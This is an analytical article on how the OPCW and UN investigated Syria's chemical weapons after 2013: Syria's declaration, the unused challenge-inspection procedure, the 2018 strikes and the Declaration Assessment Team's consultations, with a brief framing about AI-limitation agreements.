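# How the OPCW investigated Syria's chemical weapons without a challenge inspection, and whether such bodies would suit suspicions about AI

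## The chemical weapons ban, the OPCW and Syria's 2013 declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it. Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, less than four weeks after a nerve gas attack on the suburbs of Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Inspectors soon came to doubt that the declaration was complete, and chemical attacks continued. The treaty allows members to request a challenge inspection when they have such suspicions, but none ever has. The OPCW and the United Nations instead set up special teams for Syria. States that agreed to limit AI development would sooner or later face similar suspicions, and these teams are one model for dealing with them.

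### What the treaty bans

Under Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each member promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. It may not prepare to use them or help anyone else to do so, and it must destroy the weapons and production plants it already has.

Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A chemical counts as toxic if it can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on the body. Munitions and equipment designed to release such chemicals also count as chemical weapons.

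The ban covers chlorine only when it is intended for a prohibited purpose. A waterworks can lawfully keep tonnes of it, but soldiers who fill a bomb with chlorine from the same supplier have made a chemical weapon. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine which substances are routinely monitored but do not limit the ban. Chlorine is on none of them. When the OPCW's Executive Council demanded in 2020 that Syria declare its remaining weapons, it had to specify "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited", a phrase that the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) repeats. The double negative is clumsy but exact, because it covers only chlorine intended for a prohibited purpose. An inspector who finds a cylinder of chlorine therefore has to work out what its owner meant to do with it.

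### Declaration and routine inspection

A new member has 30 days to submit its declaration. It must give the location, quantity and detailed inventory of its chemical weapons, and list every production facility it has had since 1946, along with laboratories and test sites built mainly for weapons work. It must also report past transfers and present a plan for destruction. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, compare what they find with the inventory and watch the destruction. The original members had ten years to finish. A state that joins after that period must destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", and the Executive Council decides the order of destruction and the inspection procedures. That provision later became the legal basis for the special rules on Syria.

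Members report every year on the scheduled chemicals in their civilian industry and the plants that handle them. Inspectors check those plants, most strictly the ones that handle chemicals on Schedule 1, the list that includes sarin.

All of this starts from what the state has declared. Inspectors can count the shells in a declared bunker, but these inspections don't cover a bunker the state left off its list. The treaty also requires them to work in the least intrusive way that will do the job and to ask only for the information they need. These limits are reasonable for members that declare honestly and have commercial secrets to protect, but they leave much less protection against a government that omits something.

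### Who decides what

Three organs run the OPCW. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, under a Director-General who may not take instructions from any government. The Secretariat carries out inspections and tries to clear up doubts with the state concerned. If doubts remain, it must inform the Executive Council.

The Council has 41 member states, which the full membership elects for two-year terms under regional quotas. It supervises the Secretariat and considers doubts about compliance. It can ask a state to fix a problem by a set date, take the case to the full membership and, in grave and urgent cases, go directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Decisions on matters of substance need the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28, and procedural decisions need a simple majority of all members, or 21.

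The Conference of the States Parties, in which all members meet, is the OPCW's highest organ. It may take up any question within the treaty's scope, give guidelines to the other two organs, create subsidiary bodies and take measures against a state in breach. Members are supposed to seek consensus on matters of substance. If they cannot reach it, the chairman delays the vote for 24 hours while talks continue, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Procedural questions need a simple majority of those voting.

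No state has a veto in either body, but abstentions count differently in each. An abstention in the Council has the same effect as a vote against, because a proposal needs 28 votes however many members abstain, while the Conference leaves abstentions out of the count. The difference mattered for Syria because many governments preferred not to take sides. The chemical weapons specialists Hart and Trapp (2018) warned in *Collateral Damage?* that a sizeable share of members in both bodies might abstain if someone forced a vote condemning the Syrian government.

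### The Ghouta attack

Allegations of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war began in 2012. Syria had not yet joined the treaty, so the OPCW had no right to inspect it. The UN Secretary-General did have authority from the General Assembly to investigate alleged use, and he invoked it in March 2013 after Syria accused opposition groups of an attack. France, Britain and later the United States pressed him to examine allegations against the government too. Hart and Trapp recount that the argument over which cases to investigate lasted until August.

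A UN team with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization finally reached Damascus on 18 August. Early in the morning three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs around the capital where the opposition held territory. The Secretary-General told the team to put its other cases aside and go there.

The inspectors worked under ceasefires of five hours a day and spent only two hours in Moadamiyah on 26 August and five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma on 28 and 29 August. A sniper fired on their convoy on the first day. They collected 30 environmental samples, most of which contained sarin or chemicals left by its production or breakdown. The doctors examined 36 survivors and took samples from 34 of them, and blood and urine tests showed exposure to sarin in almost all. In the report, which the United Nations (2013) published on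 16 September, the team found "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered the agent. The inspectors did not say who had fired the rockets, because their task was only to establish whether and how chemical weapons had been used.

In the White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government’s Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), US officials concluded with high confidence that Syrian government forces had carried out the gas attack. They cited the intercepted communications of a senior Syrian official and satellite detections of rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports of gas on social media. Their preliminary count was 1,429 dead, including at least 426 children. Hart and Trapp write more cautiously that hundreds were killed. The US officials released only a summary of their intelligence, so outsiders could not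 check the intercepts. The Syrian government denied involvement, according to CBS News' *All of Syria's declared chemical weapons removed, official says*.

### Accession under threat of air strikes

On 10 September, US President Barack Obama (2013) said in *Address to the Nation on the Situation in Syria* that he had decided on a targeted military strike and had taken the question to Congress, but was now asking Congress to postpone its vote. Russia, Syria's ally, had offered to help push President Bashar al-Assad to give up his chemical weapons, and Obama attributed the offer partly to the threat of American force. Assad's government had by then admitted to having the weapons.

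On 12 September Syria told the UN that it would apply the treaty provisionally, and on 14 September it deposited its instrument of accession. The treaty entered into force for Syria a month later. Also on 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed a plan in Geneva, the OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). The two governments had reached a shared estimate of what Syria held. They wanted all of it gone by the middle of 2014, and they wanted inspectors to have an immediate and unfettered right to enter any site in the country. They justified these extraordinary procedures by citing the earlier use of chemical weapons in Syria and the volatility of the civil war.

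Syria therefore joined under duress, during a war that had already killed more than 100,000 people. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) said Assad had "little choice but to cooperate". A government in that position has a reason to surrender enough to prevent air strikes, but no obvious reason to surrender more. The fighting also complicated inspections, because when inspectors could not reach a site, the cause might be obstruction, real danger on the road or both.

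On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council ordered Syria to carry out the plan in its decision *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). Syria had seven days to supply further details of its weapons and 30 days to submit its formal declaration. It had to destroy its production, mixing and filling equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014. The inspectors were to start work by 1 October and report monthly. The Council gave them the right to enter any site, including, with some exceptions, sites that other members named. It also stated that the decision set no precedent.

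That evening, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013). The resolution obliged Syria to comply with the OPCW decision and added a right for the OPCW to have access to individuals it considered important to its work. If Syria failed to comply, or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, the Security Council would "impose measures under Chapter VII", the part of the UN Charter that allows for sanctions and military force.

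The ministers who had negotiated the deal disagreed about that clause on the night of the vote. US Secretary of State John Kerry said non-compliance would lead to Chapter VII action. His Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, said the resolution did not itself fall under Chapter VII and allowed no coercive measures, and that violations would have to be "100 per cent proven". The inspectors had very wide rights on paper, but in practice any penalty would need a further vote, which Russia, Syria's closest ally, could veto.

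### The declared stockpile and its destruction

By late October Syria had declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 1,230 unfilled munitions. Lederer (2013), in *Chemical watchdog*, took these figures for the Associated Press from the first report to the Security Council by the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü. Inspectors had confirmed Syria's information at 37 of the 41 facilities, but security risks kept them away from two of the sites. The OPCW's *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed* gives a more exact total of 1,328 tonnes. The stockpile included hydrogen fluoride and precursors, or ingredients, for the nerve agents sarin and VX, according to Chemistry World's *Disposal of remaining weapon precursors in the US ends destruction*.

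A joint mission of the OPCW and the UN oversaw the work from October 2013 to September 2014. According to a later OPCW account of lessons from the mission, Syria destroyed its unfilled munitions and its isopropanol, an alcohol used in making sarin, on its own territory. The chemical agents and other precursors were taken out by sea to be destroyed aboard a ship and at commercial plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States.

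The last shipment, 7.2 per cent of the declared material, left Syria in June 2014. On 23 June the OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014) announced that all of Syria's declared stock had been destroyed or removed from the country. The German foreign minister, quoted by the Arms Control Association, noted that this was nearly six months later than planned. It was still a remarkable result for a country at war, since the treaty had given its original members ten years to destroy their stocks.

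Destroying the production facilities took longer than removing the chemicals. Twelve facilities were still awaiting destruction when the last shipment left Syria. By April 2018, 25 of the 27 had been destroyed, and inspectors had only recently been able to visit the other two, near Aleppo and Damascus, for the first time. In the OPCW progress report of May 2026, the Director-General confirmed that the Secretariat had verified the destruction of all 27 facilities and of all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. He also wrote that Syria's declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete.

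### Three separate questions

A state can destroy everything it has declared and still have weapons it did not declare, and Üzümcü had warned in June 2014 that he could not say Syria no longer possessed chemical weapons. As the attacks continued, three questions kept coming up: whether the declaration was complete, whether someone had used a chemical weapon in a particular place, and who had used it.

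Answering one of these questions does not always help answer the others. The UN team at Ghouta proved that sarin had been used but did not name the culprit. If government forces used sarin after June 2014, they must have kept some back, made more or obtained it elsewhere, and any of these would cast doubt on Syria's account of its stocks. Using chlorine would have broken the treaty just as clearly, but it would be little evidence that the 2013 declaration was false, because Syria could lawfully own chlorine for civilian purposes.

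The questions also differed in how sharply they split the membership. Hart and Trapp thought in 2018 that members could still agree to go on checking the declaration and establishing whether attacks had taken place, while the naming of culprits divided them. Separate bodies took on the work:

- The Declaration Assessment Team, which the Secretariat set up in 2014, examined whether the declaration was complete.
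- The Fact-Finding Mission, also dating from 2014, investigated whether chemical weapons had been used.
- The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism looked for those responsible from 2015 to 2017, and the OPCW's own Investigation and Identification Team took up that task after a vote of the Conference in 2018.

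## The challenge inspection no state requested

The treaty does not mention any of these teams. Its procedure for suspected violations is the challenge inspection, in which any member can name a place in another member's territory and OPCW inspectors must go there at short notice. Any member could have requested one in Syria from October 2013, but *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (Trapp and Tang, 2021) reports that no state had ever requested one there or anywhere else.

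### Asking for clarification

Article IX, whose text is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, begins with milder steps than a challenge inspection. A member that doubts another's compliance can question it directly, and the other must answer within 10 days and explain how the answer resolves the doubt. The questioner can also go through the Executive Council, which forwards the question within 24 hours, allows the state 10 days to answer, and passes on the reply within another 24 hours, for a total of no more than 12 days. If the reply is poor, the questioner can demand a better one, and the Council may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to study the available information. The questioner can then request a special session of the Council and, after 60 days or sooner if it considers the case urgent, a special session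 of the Conference.

These steps do not oblige the state to let anyone in, and members disagree about whether they must come first. China, Iran and Russia have held that a state may demand an inspection only after exhausting consultations, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article Greengarden wrote as a law student at Georgetown University. The European Union disagreed, and it has much the better case on the wording. It replied that the duty to consult is "without prejudice" to the right to an inspection, and that the negotiators had deliberately softened the sentence from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible, first make every effort".

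Members do question one another in private, and the US State Department describes some of these exchanges in its annual compliance reports. But Trapp and Tang found that no member had ever filed a formal request for clarification through the Council either. Such a request sends no inspectors and reveals much less than a demand for an inspection, which suggests that members are deterred by the open accusation both procedures involve.

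### The request and the 12 hours to stop it

A state that wants an inspection sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists what the request must contain. It must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry and the size and type of the site. It must also explain the suspected violation, cite the treaty provisions concerned, include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion and name an observer. The requesting state can give the exact location later, as long as the Director-General can pass it on at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at the point of entry. A government can ask the Director-General beforehand whether the Secretariat is ready to act.

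The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to stop it. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state takes part in the decision. A government that abstains therefore helps the requesting state, whereas in the Council's usual votes an abstention hurts whoever wants action.

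Hour 0 in the timeline is when the inspectors arrive at the point of entry, usually an airport. The times apply to a site the state has not declared.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Request filed | The Director-General acknowledges it within 1 hour; the Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the inspected state which site it is |
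| Hour 0 | The inspectors arrive and present their mandate |
| By hour 12 | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| By hour 36 | The state brings the inspectors to the perimeter, and they begin monitoring the exits |
| Up to 72 hours after that | Talks on the perimeter continue; if they fail, the state's version stands |
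| By hour 108 | The state gives access inside the requested perimeter |
| At most 84 hours | The inspection lasts no longer than this unless the state agrees |
| Within 72 hours of their return | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |
| 20 and 30 days after the inspection | The inspected state receives a draft by day 20; the final report is due by day 30 |

A state that uses all the time it is allowed can therefore keep inspectors out for four and a half days after they land, or five days after it learns which site they want to see. Access is faster at declared sites, where the state must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours and let them in within another 3 or 12 hours, depending on the type of site. The long wait applies to undeclared sites, which a cheating government would most want time to clean.

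### At the perimeter

The requesting state draws the perimeter, at least 10 metres outside any building. The inspected state can propose a different one, but it must include the whole requested area and should normally run close to it. Greengarden expects that Syria would have offered a much narrower perimeter, which Part X does not allow. He also relays a more plausible warning from the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker that a state may propose a larger one. This keeps the inspectors further from the buildings that interest them and gives the state more places to hide things. By hour 108, the state must still provide access to the area originally requested, whichever perimeter is used.

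While the talks go on, the inspectors can work in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the site. They can use monitoring instruments and take samples from surfaces, air, soil and waste water. They log and film traffic at the exits. They may inspect departing vehicles other than private passenger cars, though the state can limit what they see. They may not search people leaving the site.

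### Managed access, the observer and the report

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the state negotiate over each place the inspectors want to see, under rules called managed access. The state must allow as much access as it can, given any constitutional limits on searches and seizures, but it may protect national security and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and have the inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

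In return, the state has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is innocent, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these rights to conceal a violation. A covered machine looks the same whether it is a military secret or part of a chemical weapons plant, so inspectors depend heavily on the state's efforts to explain it.

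Under one of the permitted limits, the state can have samples tested only for chemicals on the treaty's three schedules and their breakdown products. This matters especially for Syria because chlorine is unscheduled. A government suspected of filling bombs with chlorine could ask for tests that would never report the chemical, though it would still have to address the suspicion in some other way.

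The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The observer sees only what the inspected state allows, but can keep in touch with an embassy and make recommendations. The inspectors must keep the observer informed. If the inspected state refuses the observer, the final report records the refusal. The inspectors must also describe how much access and cooperation they received, so obstruction is recorded even when they find nothing else. The Council then considers whether a violation took place and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

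### The clause on named sites in Syria

Members had a second, quicker way to get Syrian sites inspected. The OPCW decision of September 2013 told the Secretariat to inspect "as soon as possible" any further site that a member identified as part of the Syrian chemical weapons programme. The Secretariat could skip a visit only if the Director-General judged it unwarranted or the governments settled the matter by consultation. If the Director-General reported delay or a lack of cooperation, the Council would meet within 24 hours to consider taking the case to the UN Security Council.

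On the day of the vote, the chemical weapons expert Jean Pascal Zanders published the draft on his website, The Trench. In *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction*, he wrote that the clause hinted strongly at a challenge inspection. He thought it would save time by avoiding a Council decision on each request and long negotiations over access. He overstated the first point, because a challenge inspection goes ahead without approval unless the Council stops it. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, judged that the clause went well beyond a normal challenge inspection, because the Council could not stop inspections under it. Trapp had advised the treaty's negotiators and spent 13 years in the Secretariat.

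Legally, the clause made a formal challenge largely unnecessary. A government that knew of a hidden Syrian weapons store could name it without compiling the request that Part X requires, and the decision did not let Syria delay the inspectors for 108 hours. But a challenge, unlike the clause, covered places with no known link to the weapons programme, allowed the accuser to propose an observer, and obliged the Council to consider the result.

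But Trapp reports that members never invoked the clause either. This weakens any explanation that blames the slow and elaborate procedure of Article IX, since governments didn't use the simpler one either. Even under the clause, they would have had to name a site and depend on Syrian officials to open it. It is also unclear how much the inspectors' right to enter any Syrian site helped in practice. In OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former Syrian government.

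The Director-General instead used his general authority to negotiate the Declaration Assessment Team and the Fact-Finding Mission with the Syrian government. This allowed inspectors to work without any one state making a public accusation. Trapp points out that members had not negotiated terms of reference for either team, so both depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and critics could attack their procedures as improvised, unlike those in Part X, which governments had spent years negotiating.

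### The strikes of April 2018

On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack struck Douma, a town near Damascus that rebels still held. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Seventy-six of them hit the Barzah research centre outside Damascus. The other two sites, near Homs, were a weapons store and an equipment store with a command post. The US Defense Department said the strikes had hit the heart of the weapons programme, but conceded that Syria could probably still carry out some further attacks.

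Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. He starts from a question raised by Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross, who asked why the United States had not used the treaty if its intelligence about the sites was so specific. The United States was able to aim 76 missiles at a group of three buildings, so it could certainly have supplied their coordinates. OPCW inspectors had also visited Barzah twice under a separate order and reported nothing contrary to the treaty. Greengarden thinks this made the site an ideal case for a more searching inspection.

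He says a challenge inspection would have allowed the United States to propose an observer to check that the inspectors were thorough. The inspectors would also have monitored the exits and could have made fuller use of instruments and samples. Syria would have had only hours to prepare, whereas it had more than five weeks before the first Barzah visit in February 2017.

He also didn't think the Council would have stopped the request. He counted 12 Council members that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes. That would have been enough, because 11 members can prevent the three-quarters majority needed to stop a request.

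Greengarden is less convincing on the alternatives. He treats an investigation of alleged use as something only the attacked state can request, which would make it useless when a government gasses its own people. But Article IX also provides for such investigations, and Trapp and Tang describe them as a particular form of challenge inspection. The three governments could therefore have demanded one at Douma itself.

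Speed is a bigger problem for his proposal. If the United States had filed a request on 8 April and the inspectors had landed the next day, Syria could lawfully have kept them out of the buildings at Barzah until about 13 April. The inspection could have lasted until 17 April, three days after the strikes. The strikes also had a different purpose. The Pentagon called them a response to the continued use of chemical weapons, and inspecting a laboratory could not have punished anyone for Douma. Inspectors could have tested whether Barzah was a legitimate target, which is a good claim but a narrower one than Greengarden's.

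### The reasons against a request

**A clean result would help the accused.** Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law whom Greengarden quotes, warned that a challenge inspection might clear a state that others still suspected. Greengarden answers that the treaty sets no limit on requests, so the accuser can try again. But each inspection that found nothing would make the next request look more like harassment, and the Council has to consider every time whether the request was abusive. The risk was acute at Barzah, where a third clean inspection just before the strikes would have made them very hard to defend. That may explain why Washington did not want another inspection, but it is a poor reason for bombing the site without one.

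**Syria could have moved some of the evidence undetected.** The timetable does not support Greengarden's claim that exit monitoring would have prevented this. Syria would have learned the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors landed and would have had another 12 hours before it needed to record any traffic. For up to a day after that, it could have kept the records itself. A day is long enough to drive away some cylinders of chlorine, but not to dismantle a production line and remove every residue. Greengarden notes that investigators found traces of sarin and mustard gas in an Iraqi village four years after aircraft had bombed it. A challenge inspection would therefore have worked better against a nerve agent laboratory than against a chlorine store.

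**The inspectors would have entered a war.** The danger was real, but it also gave the government an excuse. Syria had postponed that first visit to Barzah two days before the inspectors were due to travel, citing security. This objection is weaker for Barzah than for Douma, because Barzah was not on a front line and inspectors had already been there twice. By the time Greengarden wrote, the fighting had also died down in much of the country.

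**The accuser would have to reveal intelligence.** The Director-General sends the request to the inspected state, so Syria would have read the case against it. Greengarden replies that thousands of videos of attacks were already public, but they show victims and reveal little about what a particular building contains. His argument about coordinates is better, because the strikes revealed which buildings the three governments suspected. A request need not have revealed much more to Syria, though the word "appropriate" leaves room for dispute about how much supporting detail a state can withhold.

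**Russia would protect Syria.** It could not have found the 31 votes needed to stop the inspection, but it could have helped shield Syria from penalties afterwards. In November 2017 the Council's members had failed to agree on how to respond to an earlier sarin attack. Iran and Russia backed one draft, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and others backed a rival one. At the UN Security Council, Russia could veto any sanctions. Governments could reasonably doubt that even a clear finding would lead to a penalty, and this seems to me the most persuasive reason for not requesting an inspection.

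Greengarden also considers that Syria might have retaliated by demanding an inspection of an American site. He suggests that several states file jointly to spread the risk, and he thinks the Council would have rejected a retaliatory request as frivolous. But the same rule applies to American and Syrian requests, so the Council would have needed 31 votes within 12 hours to block the inspection, with Syria's allies voting against blocking it and cautious governments abstaining. Managed access might have limited the damage, but the United States would probably have had to admit the inspectors.

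According to Trapp, members also held back because they feared that a first challenge inspection that went badly would damage the mechanism itself. If Syria had refused entry and suffered no consequences, every other member would have learned that it could do the same.

### Iran, Salisbury and Ukraine

Governments have also chosen not to request challenge inspections in easier circumstances. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of continuing to make chemical weapons and of holding several thousand tonnes of agent, but it never requested an inspection. Iran was a member of the treaty and was not at war, and a stock of that size would have been hard to hide. Greengarden cites Tucker's guess, which fits the case, that the United States did not want to expose its sources.

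In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents. The British government told the Council that Russia had either used the agent deliberately or lost control of it, and had in either case failed for years to declare part of its chemical weapons programme. Russia denied this. Challenge inspections are meant to investigate undeclared programmes, but as of 2021 Britain had used none of the Article IX procedures, according to Trapp and Tang.

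Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW for technical assistance. In a technical assistance visit, a state invites OPCW experts to its own territory, where they can collect samples and have independent laboratories analyse them. The experts confirmed which agent the attacker had used. The arrangement suits the victim state, which controls access, can publish the findings and does not need the suspect's cooperation. But experts in Salisbury cannot inspect the Russian laboratory that may have made the poison. Trapp notes that Britain never formally pursued the question of the undeclared programme in the OPCW.

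The war in Ukraine has followed the same pattern. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of using toxic chemicals at the front and has asked the OPCW for technical assistance. The OPCW reported in 2024 and 2025 that samples contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty allows police to use but bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW did not say who had used the gas.

Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. *Следствие везли* (Фенин, 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia, reported in November 2026 that Moscow would present material on alleged Ukrainian use of toxic substances at that month's OPCW session and was counting on a visit by OPCW experts in 2027. The article gives only Russia's side, so it is evidence of what Moscow wants from the OPCW, not of what Ukrainian forces have done. Although the two states are at war and publicly accuse each other of breaking the treaty, both have preferred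 expert visits to a challenge inspection.

Trapp and Tang attribute states' general reluctance to request challenge inspections to the political consequences of a formal accusation, and note that some governments call such an inspection a "measure of last resort". The OPCW also had a long habit of deciding by consensus, but a challenge can force an early vote. A finding against a state can lead to sanctions. These explanations apply to Iran and Salisbury as well as Syria, while the war and the Russian veto alone don't explain all three cases.

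### Whether an unused right deters

Some specialists value the right to request a challenge inspection even if no state uses it. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, called the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the treaty. The case for deterrence is that a government planning a secret weapons plant must allow for inspectors arriving at any site within days, with no friendly state able to veto the visit. If such governments give up their plans, nobody will see the evidence, so we would expect no inspections if the threat worked.

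Greengarden takes the opposite view, arguing that the right can deter only if members show they are willing to use it. He quotes Tucker's warning that the first request becomes more politically charged and harder to justify every year. On this view, governments have learned from the lack of requests that they need expect nothing worse than an accusation in the press.

Syria counts against the deterrence argument. Its government knew that any member could demand an inspection, and that the 2013 clause made this easier, but it kept obstructing the inspectors and the chemical attacks continued. Syria is only one case, though, and an extreme one, because its government was fighting for survival under the protection of a permanent member of the Security Council. A state with more to lose from exposure might be more careful, but nobody can measure how many states have been.

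Deterrence also depends on whether the OPCW could carry out an inspection at a few hours' notice. It held a trial challenge inspection in the United States in 2001 and another exercise in 2011, but such practice costs money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported for Reuters that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, called the situation precarious, and the OPCW was considering a pause in its work to destroy banned munitions in Syria. If a government requested a challenge inspection today, the Secretariat might not be able to act at once, as Part X allows.

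## The Declaration Assessment Team, 2014 to 2025

The OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria reported that Syria submitted its formal declaration on 23 October 2013, four days before the deadline. Soon after Syria joined the treaty, a Canadian official told parliamentarians that Canada, its main partners and the OPCW had compared the declaration with intelligence and other sources and judged it "pretty accurate", according to openparliament.ca. They still wanted more detail on some points.

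In April 2014, Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü set up the Declaration Assessment Team (DAT) to deal with the gaps and contradictions the Secretariat had found in Syria's declaration. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the team held five rounds of consultations with the Syrian government that year. The early optimism may still have been reasonable. Intelligence agencies could probably confirm that the declared stockpile was about the size they expected, but they would have known much less about individual laboratories, old weapons tests and shells scrapped years earlier.

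### Strong rights on paper

The team consisted of Secretariat experts from several fields. According to the OPCW's web page *Declaration Assessment Team*, their task was to verify whether Syria's declarations were accurate and complete, as the treaty, the OPCW's decisions and Security Council resolution 2118 required.

Üzümcü had created the team on his own general authority. The Executive Council backed it afterwards, most explicitly in March 2016, when it asked the Secretariat to continue checking the declaration through the DAT. The Council's backing made the team harder to dismiss as the Director-General's private initiative but gave it no new powers.

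On paper, the team hardly needed more legal powers, because it could use the wide access rights inspectors had held since September 2013. Resolution 2118 also obliged Syria to accept the personnel the OPCW chose.

In practice the team could do very little in Syria without the help of Syrian officials, who issued the visas, agreed the dates, brought technical experts to meetings and handed over documents. The weapons programme went back more than four decades and had operated at dozens of locations, and most of the people who could explain it worked or had worked for the government. If officials refused to help, the team could report the refusal, but it could not force its way into a site or punish anyone.

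### How a round of consultations worked

The team began each inquiry by comparing what Syria had declared with documents, videos, interviews, its own observations at the sites and laboratory results from samples. When it found a contradiction, it questioned the Syrian National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. The Authority could explain the contradiction or amend the declaration. The team then checked the answer against its other evidence and either closed the issue or kept it open, often with further questions that the answer had raised.

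The OPCW's *Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* describes one such cycle in the spring of 2019. The two sides had agreed in Beirut that February to resume work. They met in The Hague from 18 to 21 March for the twentieth round, went through every outstanding issue and drew up an action plan for each. The team then travelled to Syria for the twenty-first round, from 10 to 17 April. It held technical meetings, conducted one interview, visited five sites and collected 33 samples for independent laboratories to analyse.

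The visit's one clear success was that Syria acknowledged research and development on some chemical warfare agents it had never declared. The team had found traces of these agents in samples from 2016, three years before the admission, and such a delay was not unusual in its work.

During the visit, the team also noticed gas cylinders by the road behind a declared production facility. Syrian officials said that the cylinders had been meant to store chemicals for production and that Syria had declared them. The Secretariat could not confirm this or establish where the cylinders came from, so it opened another issue and asked Syria to leave them in place. It also planned to have Syria declare and destroy them, as it had with earlier finds of this kind.

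Samples were the team's best evidence because Syria could not revise them. But a trace of a nerve agent shows only that the agent, or something that breaks down in the same way, was once there. Inspectors cannot determine from it how much Syria made, and they may not be able to determine when. The team needed records and witnesses for that, and Syria controlled both. Outsiders have less information still, because the Secretariat published mainly its conclusions and gave the details of the rounds to member states in restricted reports.

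### The Council steps in, 2016

After 15 rounds, the Secretariat could make no further progress on nine of 17 unresolved issues. The Executive Council expressed concern about this in decision EC-81/DEC.4, the OPCW's *Report by the Director-General Regarding the Declaration and Related Submissions* (2016). It asked the team to speed up its work and Üzümcü to take the matter up with Syrian officials himself. It also called on Syria to cooperate fully and asked for a report on the unresolved issues at every future session. The decision set no deadline or penalty for Syria.

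Üzümcü reported back on 6 July 2016, in the OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic*. Communication had remained open, and Syria had supplied new information and amended parts of its declaration, but none of this resolved the outstanding issues. In many cases the new information differed considerably from Syria's earlier account or raised new questions, and in some it contradicted that account. The number of issues had risen steadily since the team began its work.

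He named two obstacles in particular. Syria had produced few original documents, so the Secretariat could not corroborate much of what officials told it. The team had also been unable to talk to the senior leaders of the weapons programme, who would have known its full extent.

The sampling results were the most damaging part of the report. Most showed chemicals that the team had not expected or that Syria had not declared, and the Secretariat found many of Syria's explanations scientifically or technically implausible. Syria originally declared four chemical warfare agents and added a fifth after talking to the team, but the samples indicated five more. Syria then admitted research and development on one of those five but did not adequately explain the other four.

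Üzümcü concluded that more effort of the same kind was unlikely to achieve much unless Syria changed its approach. The Secretariat carried on anyway for nearly nine years and obtained more admissions, so his forecast was slightly too pessimistic, but he was right about the main problem.

### Ten years of amendments

The table shows how the record developed. The figures come from the Council's 2016 decision, the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Cannot Be Considered Accurate, Complete* (on a Security Council meeting in December 2020), Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022), and the United Nations' *Two New Outstanding Issues with Syria’s Chemical Weapon Declarations ‘Extremely Worrying’* (on a meeting in September 2024). A dash means the source gives no figure.

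| Date | Rounds held | Issues opened since 2014 | Issues still open | Amendments to the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 15 | – | 17 | – |
| December 2020 | 23 | – | 19 | – |
| January 2022 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 17 |
| September 2024 | 27 | 26 | 19 | 20 |

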